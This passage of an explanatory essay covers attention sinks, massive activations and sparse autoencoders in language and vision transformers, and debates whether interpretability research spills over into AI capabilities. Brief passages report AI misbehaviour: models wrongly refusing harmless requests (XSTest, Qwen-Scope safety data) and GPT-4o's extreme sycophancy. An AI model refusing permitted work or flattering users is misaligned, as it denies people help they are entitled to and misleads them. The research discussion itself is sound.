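| No registers, PC1 bypassed | 96.2% | 57.2 | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Added register, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 18.6 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Trained registers cut PC1's share of the variance from 96% to 4% and almost closed the gap between the two errors, but only because the total error rose nearly to the level of the content error, which itself rose from 34% to 44%. The total error became a better measure of how well the SAE reconstructs content, but the SAE did not improve. The two content errors are not strictly comparable, because each is a share of a different amount of variance. High-norm patches may also vary in directions other than PC1, and that variation could be easy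 to reconstruct.

The share of features that recur across seeds also fell, from 29% to 16%. Bypassing PC1 in the original model lowered the share by about the same amount, so many of the recurring features had probably been representing PC1. These SAEs were trained on only 512 images, and larger training sets might give more stable features.

The first row also shows that a model can have large internal outliers even when none appear at its output. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of the original register study and found no high-norm patches in DINOv2-base. They measured norms at the end of the model, whereas Delisle and Tan measured them in the middle. The larger DINOv2-L had a prominent artifact in its attention map without a matching high-norm patch. Researchers checking a model for these artifacts should therefore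 measure norms and attention separately, at the layer they plan to study.

### Clean attention maps that still mislead

A common way to explain an image model's output is to plot the class token's attention to the patches in the last layer. This assumes that the summary of the image is built from those patches. In a model with registers, the attention output for the class token has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j,$$

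where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ a value vector. The map shows only the first part.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested how much the registers, which the attention map leaves out, contribute to the output. They restricted the last attention layer to either patches or registers and compared the result with the normal output. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, registers alone came closer than patches alone. For one image, the patch part and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.009, so the clean attention map showed almost nothing about how the model formed its output.

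Leaving out the registers does not solve this. In the largest model without them, the class token's final vector comes mostly from its own earlier state, which the residual stream carries forward. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the earlier layers, but they have not tested whether such models would perform as well.

Attention maps that look cleaner do not always score better. Jiang and colleagues turned attention maps into outlines of the main object and measured how well they overlapped with outlines drawn by people. The score was 38.3 for plain DINOv2, 38.9 with an added register and 33.9 for the version trained with registers. The version trained with registers classified more pixels correctly (91.4%, against 87.6% for the other two), but it came from a separate training run, so registers may not have caused either difference.

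Registers move attention sinks rather than remove them. In the largest DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues found that registers absorbed most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the class token. Most of the new sinks were suppressing, and a smaller group were broadcasting. Some newer designs use registers to carry much more information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a vision model for sequences of images, uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks. Anyone explaining such a model has to interpret its registers too.

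Gates can also replace one kind of sink with another. Fesser and colleagues trained large image models with and without gated attention. Gates reduced suppressing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway that pools information from all tokens and returns it to each one, with a penalty that discourages attention from doing the same. This lowered broadcasting sinks in the gated model to 0.53 per image. Without gates, the pathway and penalty lowered them to 0.04, but classification accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, so a low sink count is a poor measure of a model's quality.

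### Does Gemma 2's design explain its cleaner results?

The two Gemma 2 models in Delisle and Tan's study had the lowest PC1 shares (about 70% and 78%) and did not have unstable top features. Both use sandwich norm, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 in the 7-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. These results suggest that the extra normalization made Gemma 2's SAEs more reliable, but no one seems to have tested this directly.

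A rough calculation shows that the effect could be large. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens have a spike of size $A$ in one channel, and each of the 4,096 channels otherwise has a variance of 1. PC1's share is then about

$$w_1 \approx \frac{p(1-p)A^2}{p(1-p)A^2 + 4096}.$$

If 1% of tokens have a spike, this gives 97% for a spike of 3,818 and 40% for one of 520. The content error would be about 36 times the total error in the first case and 1.7 times in the second. The calculation assumes ordinary values are the same size in both models, which may not be true.

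Two observations weaken the inference. First, when the input has no beginning-of-sequence marker, PC1's share falls to 9% in Gemma-2-2B but stays at 98% in Llama-3.1-8B. So the models also differ in which tokens trigger a spike, and sandwich norm does not obviously explain that difference. Second, the Gemma 3 models also use sandwich norm, yet they produce some of the largest activations recorded, and the scores of most released SAEs for Gemma-3-1B still understate the content error by about a factor of two.

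To test this properly, researchers would train pairs of models that differ only in whether they normalize block outputs, with several random seeds for each design. They would then train the same kind of SAE on every model and compare PC1's share, the content error and the recurrence of the top 50 features. If sandwich norm is the cause, those features should recur more often in the models that have it. The models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues would be a good start.

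### Learned sinks and gates

Few published studies seem to apply SAEs, probes or circuit analysis to language models with learned sinks or gates. The probe experiment in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* is the closest to a direct comparison, and there just standardizing the channels gave most of the benefit of a gated model.

Even the redesigned models require some preprocessing, because outlier dimensions persist. Besides those in GPT-OSS, Qiu and colleagues found one in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. The model's largest activation is only 38.5, but channel 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens. Such a channel can inflate cosine similarities and, if its value is nearly constant, cause dead features in an SAE.

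A gate also makes attention maps harder to read in one respect. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a content word, but its gate is at 0.05. The map shows a strong connection, but the word contributes only 0.045 times its value vector. In a model with sinks, the map would show most of the attention going to the sink. If the head has a separate gate for each channel, no single number can correct the map, so researchers have to look at the gated output.

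The best evidence that learned sinks make models easier to interpret comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then searched for circuits, the small sets of connected parts that perform a given task. Some of the models had learned sinks, which they report made the attention circuits cleaner with little effect on how well the models predicted code.

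One of these circuits determines whether a Python list is closed with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal that marks open brackets, and the average indicates how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. In a flat list, the head's attention scores are far below the learned sink's, so it outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, they are far above it, and the head signals that two brackets are needed. The sink sets the threshold between these cases, so describing it as a place to dump surplus attention would leave out this step.

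The explanation also predicted the model's mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long diluted the average, and the model then closed the list with only one bracket.

It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models with learned sinks, such as GPT-OSS. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well, but they attribute the difference to the sparse weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Ordinary models spread concepts over many neurons, and still do so with a learned sink.

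## Who found what, and which way the findings travelled

Learned sinks began as an engineering device and later helped interpretability by giving Gao and colleagues cleaner circuits. People who worry that safety research speeds up AI progress will care more about findings that went the other way, from interpretability to engineering. Tracing a finding's path means asking who made it, for what purpose, with what tools, and who used it next. Most findings about sinks and massive activations came from people who were studying language or trying to make models cheaper, more stable or able to run for longer, and few came from people working on safety.

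### Studying language with BERT

Clark and colleagues, three of them at Stanford and one at Facebook, used attention maps and gradients to study what the trained BERT model had learned about language. Their main results were linguistic. One attention head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time. Another matched a phrase such as "she" to the right earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for the same word. A classifier built on attention maps and word vectors recovered 77% of the grammatical links in newspaper sentences. They also noticed the heavy attention to separators, but did not propose changing BERT because of it.

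Other BERT researchers used the finding next, partly as a warning. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this research, reported that many studies left out the special tokens and looked only at attention between words, which is risky if the model relies on those tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues then measured vector lengths to correct the attention maps, and Timkey and van Schijndel found rogue dimensions while studying how well models represent word meaning. All of them were analysing existing models.

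### Outliers as an obstacle to quantization

Dettmers and colleagues encountered the outliers in 2022 while working out how to run large models in 8 bits. A short history of the subject in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts Timkey and van Schijndel first and the quantization studies after them. This order is chronological and does not show influence, since an engineer whose 8-bit model fails can find the outliers without having read about word similarity.

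In 2023 Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort published *Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing*. The idea is the same as the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues had proposed for BERT, used here as a design goal. According to Qiu and colleagues, gating the attention reduced both the extreme concentration of attention on a few tokens and the outliers, in BERT and in vision transformers. Quantization researchers therefore had a gate that reduced sinks two years before the Qwen team published its own.

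### An internship project on long conversations

StreamingLLM began in the summer of 2023, when an intern at Meta was asked to make a language model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. According to the former intern's account, published by MIT HAN Lab, a plain sliding window failed. The intern then plotted the attention patterns of models such as Llama-2 and saw that most layers attended to the start of the text. The name "attention sink" came from graph theory, where a sink is a node that things flow into but not out of.

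An attention map is an interpretability tool by most definitions, but the purpose here was to repair a cache. The account mentions BERT's separator tokens as a precedent but does not say that they prompted the discovery. It also notes that researchers at Meta found similar behaviour in vision transformers that same summer. Several groups seem to have found the artifact independently, which is unsurprising because it occurs in nearly every transformer.

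Engineers took up the finding within months. In December 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI used attention sinks to generate text without a length limit on an iPhone. *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design*, a talk by Xiangming Gu of Google DeepMind and the National University of Singapore, describes other uses. One method shrinks the KV cache by keeping only the sink and recent tokens. Another, IntactKV, quantizes a model but keeps the sink's cache entries at full precision. A third uses sinks to generate long illustrated stories.

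### From massive activations to attention biases

The 2024 paper on massive activations built directly on this work. To test whether a model needs the artifact, Sun and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, one of them with the extra sink token that Xiao and colleagues had introduced. In another, they gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the head's output is then

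$$\frac{e^{q\cdot k'}\,v' + \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{e^{q\cdot k'} + \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}.$$

Averaged over 50 sentences of 30 tokens each, most of the attention went to the added pair.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the key or the value mattered. A learned key was enough to draw the sink away from the first token, but a learned value by itself hardly changed anything. With only the learned value, 17.5% of heads had a sink on the first token, compared with 18.2% in the ordinary model, and the validation loss was 3.73 in both.

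The formula shows how close several later designs are to each other. If $v'$ is zero, the extra term appears only in the denominator. If $k'$ is also zero, that term equals 1, which gives Evan Miller's off-by-one attention. If a learned number replaces $q\cdot k'$ instead, the result is the learned sink in GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS design is only a step or two from any of these papers, so it is hard to say whose work led to it.

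### Who deserves credit for OpenAI's learned sink?

MIT HAN Lab credits StreamingLLM for OpenAI's sink design, although OpenAI says only that its design is similar to two earlier ones. The lab also says that StreamingLLM's trained sink is a whole token, whose key can match some queries better than others, while OpenAI's is a single number per head that is the same for every query.

Gu, an outsider to OpenAI, suggests why the company might have wanted such a device. One reason is that layers with short windows lose their natural sink, and another is that a weaker sink on the first token should shrink the outliers, which would make quantization easier and training more stable. The massive activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report in gpt-oss-20b are evidence against the second reason. In their survey, Su and colleagues class the learned numbers in GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash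 as applications of the insight that a sink acts like a fixed bias. That classification is reasonable, but it doesn't show how either company arrived at its design.

The later influence is easier to trace, since DeepSeek cites both OpenAI and StreamingLLM for the sink in its V4 models. If StreamingLLM does deserve the credit, then people who looked inside a model while trying to keep a chatbot running prompted a change in some of the most widely used open models.

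### Qwen's gate began with an ablation

The gate came from another kind of research. Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team ran an ablation of Switch Heads, a 2024 design by Csordás and colleagues, simplifying it piece by piece to see which pieces mattered. In Switch Heads, an attention layer has several alternative key or value matrices, called experts. Each token uses only some of them, and a learned score between 0 and 1 scales what each expert contributes.

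| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Keys and values, 8 of 8 experts | 5.847 | 59.17 | 52.54 |
| Values, 2 of 8 experts | 5.870 | 59.10 | 53.53 |
| Values, 4 of 4 experts | 5.820 | 59.02 | 52.77 |
| Values, 1 of 1 expert | 5.808 | 59.32 | 53.53 |

The version with a single expert had the lowest perplexity and the highest MMLU score, even though it had no choice of experts to make. The only part of Switch Heads left in it was the score that scales the output, which is a gate. The team then compared gating variants.

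The team turned to sinks when it tried to explain the results. Most gate values in the best version were close to zero, so the researchers guessed that the gate filters out irrelevant context and should make sinks unnecessary. They then found that attention to the first token had dropped. Another measurement fits this explanation and suggests that the gate takes over the sink's role. The average size of the attention output was 0.71 before gating and 0.05 after it, which is close to the level in a model without gates.

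The scores would have improved even if nobody had known about sinks. Recurrent networks have used gates since 1997, long before the sink literature. But the team learned what to look for from earlier sink research, which also gave the paper part of its title.

Gates and sandwich norm both shrink massive activations, so the researchers tried to stabilize training by clipping the output of every attention and feed-forward block. Training still broke down at a learning rate of 0.008, whether they set the limit at 300 or 100. They concluded that large values in the residual stream are not the only cause of the instability.

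### From one layer to better scores

In a May 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues at Rutgers, Wake Forest and Meta studied massive activations and used their findings to develop a method for improving models. They traced the activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where RMSNorm and the feed-forward block together amplify the first token. This agrees with the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the step-up block in Qwen3-8B is the feed-forward block of layer 7.

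Shi and colleagues argue that attention responds less to the input because the vector it receives for the first token is nearly constant. Their method, WeMask, makes this vector less constant by setting to zero the channels with the largest learned RMSNorm scales. Engineers can apply the mask to a trained model or keep it on during fine-tuning. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The middle columns show results with 10% of the channels masked, and the last column shows the best result across five masking rates and both ways of using the mask.

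| Test | Fine-tuned, no mask | Mask added afterwards | Mask during fine-tuning | Best of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| MMLU | 53.8 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 20.3 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2022–2024 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| MATH-500 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| XSTest | 66.2 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 79.8 |

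In the abstract, the researchers report improvements in instruction following and mathematics. They measured instruction following with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions after fine-tuning the model on instructions, and the average score rose by half a point. On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition with 90 problems over the three years tested, the best setting solved about two more problems, which is within the variation between runs. GSM8K scores rose by 1 to 2 points, but the researchers cut off answers after 128 tokens. The cutoff probably explains why a model that scored 86% in Sok and colleagues' tests scored only 20% here. With this cutoff, a model that merely gave shorter answers would also have gained.

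The largest change was on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Masking every channel of the first token gave the best score, but it also cut the average on the knowledge tests from 64.4 to 37.9.

Results after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems were mixed. Adding the mask raised the AIME score from 7.4 to 9.3 and lowered the MATH-500 score from 43.7 to 43.5. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask to the finished model slightly lowered all five scores.

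The analysis did guide the choice of channels, though. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 80.3% without masking. It fell to 56.0% when random channels were masked and to 49.2% when the channels with the largest activations were masked, but was 81.0% with WeMask. A finding about massive activations therefore did lead to better scores, but the gains are small and depend on the model. The researchers' stated aims were to understand models and improve their performance, and safety was one of the uses they tested.

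### Sparse autoencoders and the engineering literature

Interpretability researchers have borrowed heavily from this engineering work. Delisle and Tan draw on StreamingLLM, the massive-activations paper, register tokens and rogue dimensions to explain where the dominant direction in the activations they study comes from. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who traced massive activations to individual weights in early feed-forward blocks. Delisle and Tan took mainly the explanation from these papers, since their repair works without it.

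*Qwen-Scope* shows SAEs travelling the other way, into the hands of a company that builds models. The Qwen team released 14 groups of SAEs for seven of its models and presents them as tools for developing models as well as analysing them. Alibaba Cloud went further in announcing the release, with the claim that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". The team used the SAEs for several jobs:

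- **Choosing benchmarks.** A benchmark is redundant if a few of its questions rank models as well as the whole set does. The team estimated this from how quickly new questions stop activating new features. Over 17 benchmarks, the estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured by running 26 model checkpoints.
- **Detecting toxic text.** A rule that flags a text if any of a few features fires had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.90 in English. Features found in English worked well in Russian and French, and much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.
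- **Writing safety data.** The team looked for safety-related features that its training examples never activated, and generated new examples to activate them.
- **Preventing stray languages.** During fine-tuning, a penalty on language features cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%.
- **Stopping endless repetition.** In reinforcement learning, the team steered the model into repeating itself, so that it could learn from the bad examples. An earlier attempt to steer it towards good answers had failed, because steering could not produce correct reasoning in several steps.

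Trained on 4,000 of the new safety examples and 4,000 ordinary ones, Qwen3-8B reached a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples and 78.75% for 120,000. But this measure averages performance on harmful and harmless requests, and the whole gain over the 8,000 ordinary examples came from harmless requests. The model wrongly refused 20.5% of these, down from 34.5%, while harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time, up from 22%.

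Most of these jobs improve the finished product without making the model more capable, but choosing benchmarks could speed up development in general by making testing cheaper.

### What counts as interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that this history shows interpretability research improving AI. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire held in August 2025, in response to critics who say the field has produced no major innovations. Potts replies that long study of attention, including outlier values and attention sinks, "has led to numerous fundamental improvements". He counts this work as interpretability, even though much of it was informal and relied on intuition. His other examples include register tokens, and new kinds of sequence model that followed the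 discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

Whether Potts is right about sinks depends on what "interpretability" means. The table sorts the cases by a broad meaning, which covers any study of a model's internals, and a narrow one, which covers only the methods closely associated with safety researchers, such as SAEs and circuit analysis.

| Change to models | What led to it | Any look inside a model | Safety researchers' own methods |
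|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM's cache | Plots of Llama-2's attention | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's learned sink | Perhaps StreamingLLM or off-by-one attention | Probably | No |
| Qwen's gated attention | Test scores of simplified Switch Heads | Only to explain it afterwards | No |
| WeMask | Measurements of hidden states and weights | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning with *Qwen-Scope* | SAE features | Yes | Yes |

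Potts writes that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis counts as interpretability, Potts is largely right, although gated attention is a weaker example than it seems. But on that broad meaning the claim can hardly be false, and we learn little from it about any particular field.

On the narrow meaning, the sink literature offers almost no support. Researchers relied on attention plots, norms and test scores to find and use sinks, usually to solve an engineering problem. Potts does not claim otherwise, and thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. For example, OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without analysing the model's internals. Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

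*Qwen-Scope* is the only case in the table that fits the narrow meaning. Its benefits came from features for toxicity, language and repetition, while massive activations were only a nuisance to filter out.

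## The argument that capability spillover is hard to avoid

Capability spillover occurs when safety research makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper. Research on attention sinks has produced little of it, since engineers made most of the useful findings. But that may only mean that safety researchers' methods have been too weak to help anyone much. If the methods improve, massive activations are a likely source of spillover, because they cause problems for both safety researchers and engineers.

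"Hard to avoid" can mean three things. Spillover might be impossible to avoid, meaning that all useful safety work on these artifacts also strengthens models. It might be avoidable, but with drawbacks such as slower safety research. Or it might be easy to avoid, but researchers seldom have reason to, because the capability gains are small or would happen anyway. Researchers would have to ask whether to do the work at all in the first case, but could publish as usual in the third.

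The argument that spillover is hard to avoid has four premises:

1. Reliable safety tools must deal with massive activations and attention sinks.
2. Dealing with them requires understanding them.
3. That understanding helps engineers build stronger or cheaper models.
4. Researchers cannot share it for one use and withhold it from the other.

All four must hold for the same piece of research. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the conclusion would hold in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of cases, so spillover could be common without being inevitable.

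### Which safety tools need a theory of sinks?

Sparse autoencoders are the best evidence that safety tools must handle the artifacts, which can also distort cosine similarities and difference-of-means directions. But trained probes usually work despite them, and tests of a model's behaviour don't use its activations.

Researchers can sometimes deal with the artifacts without understanding them. Delisle and Tan compared their PC1 bypass with PCA whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, using 64 coefficients for each token. Whitening lowered the content error by 39.4%, and bypass lowered it by 37.6%. Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value, so it is not a perfect substitute, but neither method requires a theory of sinks. They also cite a 2025 paper by Saraswatula and Klindt, which found that whitening improves sparse probing before anyone had traced the SAE problem to massive activations.

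A researcher who filters tokens needs to know which ones carry the spikes, but can find them by measuring the length of each token's vector. A deeper theory is more useful for designing a new model without the artifacts, because the designer must know which parts to change and what should replace them. The premise that safety work requires understanding is therefore plausible for redesigning models but weak for analysing existing ones.

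### What the understanding is worth to engineers

Judging how much a finding helps engineers requires a measure. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for cases where a method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities, and they ask safety researchers to measure both. For example, a model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, which is a capability gain, so they advise people who want a clear safety benefit to work on honesty and calibration instead.

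The training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a change to normalization can be worth. Sandwich norm lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. Doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens, without sandwich norm, lowered it to 9.5. The training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so sandwich norm provided this fraction of the benefit of doubling the text:

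$$\frac{\ln(10.1/9.8)}{\ln(10.1/9.5)} \approx \frac{0.030}{0.061} \approx 0.49.$$

If the loss falls steadily with each doubling, the improvement is equivalent to training on about $2^{0.49} \approx 1.4$ times as much text. The published perplexities are rounded, so the multiplier could be between about 1.25 and 1.6, and the estimate rests on one run of each kind. The Qwen team saw a much smaller benefit from sandwich norm in its runs. Still, a change equivalent to 40% more training text would interest any laboratory.

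Gains related to sinks and interpretability come in several kinds, which are hard to put on one scale:

| Kind of gain | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Sandwich norm | Perplexity 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Cheaper long conversations | StreamingLLM | Up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window |
| A tidier product | Language penalty based on *Qwen-Scope* features | Answers with unwanted Chinese: 0.81% → 0.22% |
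| Faster development | Choosing benchmarks with SAE features | No measured saving of time |
| A better research tool | PC1 bypass | No gain for the language model |

The first two are the largest, and neither came from safety research.

A clearer case of influence comes from outside the sink literature. In December 2022, researchers published H3, a language-model design that replaces most attention with a state space model, which carries information forward in a running summary. To find out what state space models lacked, the researchers tested them on associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and must later match one symbol to its partner. They sketched how a two-layer attention model could solve this task and credited the idea to Anthropic's work on induction heads.

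For a text of $N$ tokens, the compute needed for attention grows with $N^2$, while the compute needed for the state space part grows with $N\log N$. If a text grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, attention needs 256 times as much compute and the state space part about 22 times as much. Hyena, a later design that builds on H3, also credits research on how transformers work.

These acknowledgements show that interpretability influenced the designers, but not that they would have failed without it or how much time it saved them. H3 was also a new design that might process long texts more efficiently, and its influence on later models is a separate question from how well it worked.

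People were already arguing over this record in May 2023, in the comments on a forum post called *Request*. One commenter challenged others to name a single substantial advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and put the research's capability externalities at "pretty much zero". Another named Hyena but said its value depended on whether it delivered what its paper promised. The discussion predates newer tools such as *Qwen-Scope*, so it cannot settle what they do.

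Interpretability could influence capabilities more in the future than its small record suggests, if the field is about to improve. A comment on Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) gives one reason to expect this. The commenter thought most advances had come from trying changes and keeping the ones that worked. As models grow more expensive, so do these trials, and developers may look to interpretability for ideas. Rising costs do put pressure on developers, but they can run the trials on smaller models. Xiaomi, for example, chose its attention layout by training models about a tenth of the final size.

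### Can researchers share a finding selectively?

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but thinks some of it should eventually become private. In the same post, he encourages researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. They could still share it freely within a network of people at different organizations who had promised not to use it to advance that frontier.

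Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet close to such findings, and that secrecy would hinder a field that needed to grow. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a strategic difference would run into serious capability gains before it solved the safety problem, and would have to go private before then. He considered direct capabilities research a much more urgent candidate for secrecy. In *Request*, he asked people to stop advancing capabilities for their own sake, and in the comments he exempted alignment researchers who do so only as a regretted side effect.

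The argument against selective sharing is that a public paper reaches everyone, and most people in machine learning do not work on safety. Authors cannot withdraw a finding once others have copied it. A series of harmless papers also does not show that the next one will be harmless, since a few findings may account for most of the spillover.

Smaller circles are possible, but sinks are an unpromising secret. Anyone with an open model can plot its attention or print its largest activations, and several groups found the artifacts independently. This makes selective sharing hard, but also reduces the harm from sharing openly. If publication brings a capability gain forward by a time $\Delta t$, and having the gain earlier is worth $g$ per month, the spillover is roughly

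$$\text{spillover} \approx g\,\Delta t.$$

A large gain that engineers would have found a week later may matter less than a modest one they would have missed for years. The easier a finding is to make, the less the safety researchers' paper adds, so the premise that a finding cannot be kept from engineers is in tension with the premise that safety research helps them.

This reasoning can become an excuse. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that advancing capabilities does more harm than it seems to, even if others would soon do similar work. Its example of this reasoning is Paul Christiano's defence of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. One difficulty is that $\Delta t$ is a guess about what others would have done, usually made by someone who wants to publish. Small advances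 can also add up if many researchers excuse themselves in the same way.

Withholding results also slows safety research. A comment on Soares's interpretability post compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improve through use and thousands of small changes. On that view, secrecy does more harm than it would if the field needed one big insight. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. The figure is only illustrative, but the comment shows that someone can expect spillover and still favour publication.

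### Publishing a repair for SAEs

Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass is the easiest case to judge. They released their code and SAEs, which are all another group would need. The bypass improves the SAE without changing the language model.

When a standard SAE's reconstructions replace Qwen-2.5-7B's activations, the model's loss is 2.63. Bypass lowers this to about 2.58, but even a perfect reconstruction would only return the loss to its original 2.51. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, bypass therefore gives the researcher a better tool without increasing general capabilities.

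An engineer might still borrow the idea for quantization by removing the PC1 part from each vector, keeping its single coefficient in 16 bits and rounding the remainder to 8 bits. In the earlier example with spikes of 1,000 and 500, if PC1 pointed exactly along the two spikes, this would shrink the rounding step from 7.9 to about 0.008. But engineers have had mixed precision since 2022, so the bypass paper would give them another version of something they can already do.

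This is a counterexample to the claim that spillover is unavoidable. A tool can evidently be useful for reading models without making them more capable or efficient, though this example doesn't show that repairs are always this harmless.

### Publishing the cause of the spikes

An explanation of which block creates the spikes, and how normalization turns them into sinks, is more likely to help engineers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues present theirs as relevant to quantization, pruning, cache management and long texts, not as safety research. But a safety team could have published the same analysis, so it is a fair test of what would follow if one did.

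An engineer who read the paper would learn that normalizing each block's output shrinks the spikes. But the designs it tests were not new. It credits sandwich norm to a 2021 paper and DynamicTanh to a 2025 one, and takes the idea of gated attention from the Qwen team. The paper adds an explanation of how these designs affect the artifacts and a comparison on one set of models. This could save a reader some trial and error, but anyone who had tried sandwich norm earlier could already have gotten its estimated benefit.

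The paper also proposes the sink ratio as a proxy for whether training is going well. With better settings, more heads usually had a sink, and doubling the training text raised the ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%. However, keeping the learning rate constant instead of letting it fall also raised the ratio, to 56.8%, while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. A reliable proxy might help developers spot a failing run, but this one would add little because they can measure the loss directly.

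Its results on the size of attention heads look more practical. With the total width of all heads fixed at 4,096, 512 heads of 8 dimensions gave a perplexity of 10.7, and 32 heads of 128 dimensions gave 10.1. Using 16 heads of 256 dimensions did not improve it further. The baseline already used 32 heads of 128 dimensions, so the experiment explained existing practice but did not improve on it.

Publication probably causes some spillover here, mostly by saving engineers time. A later designer could save more time by combining the explanation with something new. But the paper also reports that models can lose their spikes or their sinks without predicting text worse, which is useful to someone who wants a model that is easier to interpret and does not care about a better score.

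### Adding a gate without studying sinks

An engineer might multiply the output of attention by a gate and keep the gate because benchmark scores rise. This is close to what happened at Qwen, where the team looked at sinks only after it had the scores. The capability gain was not spillover, because it didn't depend on safety research or a theory of sinks. If a safety researcher had published a paper recommending the same gate a month earlier, people might have credited the paper with a gain that would have happened anyway.

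The gate's measured effect on capability also depends on the setting. In the runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, one gate per head removed most of the sinks and left perplexity unchanged. A safety researcher could report this as a change to the model's internals with no capability gain. In the Qwen team's models, one gate per head lowered perplexity by about 4%, so the same proposal would fail a test for spillover that it would pass in the first setting.

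Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capabilities work that benefits safety, such as pretraining, which makes models more robust as well as more accurate. If gated models turn out to be easier to interpret, safety researchers will have benefited from ordinary engineering. They could accept that benefit without having caused the gain in performance.

The Qwen team found the gate by trial and error, which weakens any claim that keeping the theory private would have stopped the gain. Understanding could still help, since a theory might have led the team to the gate sooner.

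### Keeping the analysis private

If a laboratory discovers what causes its model's spikes and tells no one outside, its own engineers can still use the finding. To prevent spillover, the laboratory would have to withhold the analysis from the people who design its models, who are also the people who could build a version that is easier to interpret. A rule that only kept the finding from competitors would leave the capability gain in place and deprive outside safety researchers of the explanation.

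Releasing a model's weights reveals part of its design. People can see and copy the learned sinks in GPT-OSS without knowing how OpenAI arrived at the design. A company that sells access to a closed model can hide much more.

The *Qwen-Scope* report does not give the cutoff for its length filter, so Delisle and Tan had to try cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. All three removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested, and lowered the ratio of content error to total error from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The omission caused some extra work but did not change the result. Checking the SAEs would have been much harder if the Qwen team had also withheld the dictionaries or the model.

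The kind of private network Soares describes would reduce this drawback, because its members could check one another's work. It would still exclude newcomers and researchers without the right contacts, and it would depend on members keeping their promises when a finding becomes valuable. Others can repeat analysis of sinks on open models, so keeping it private would delay them only a little. The drawbacks could be worth accepting for a finding that required unusual data or a very large closed model.

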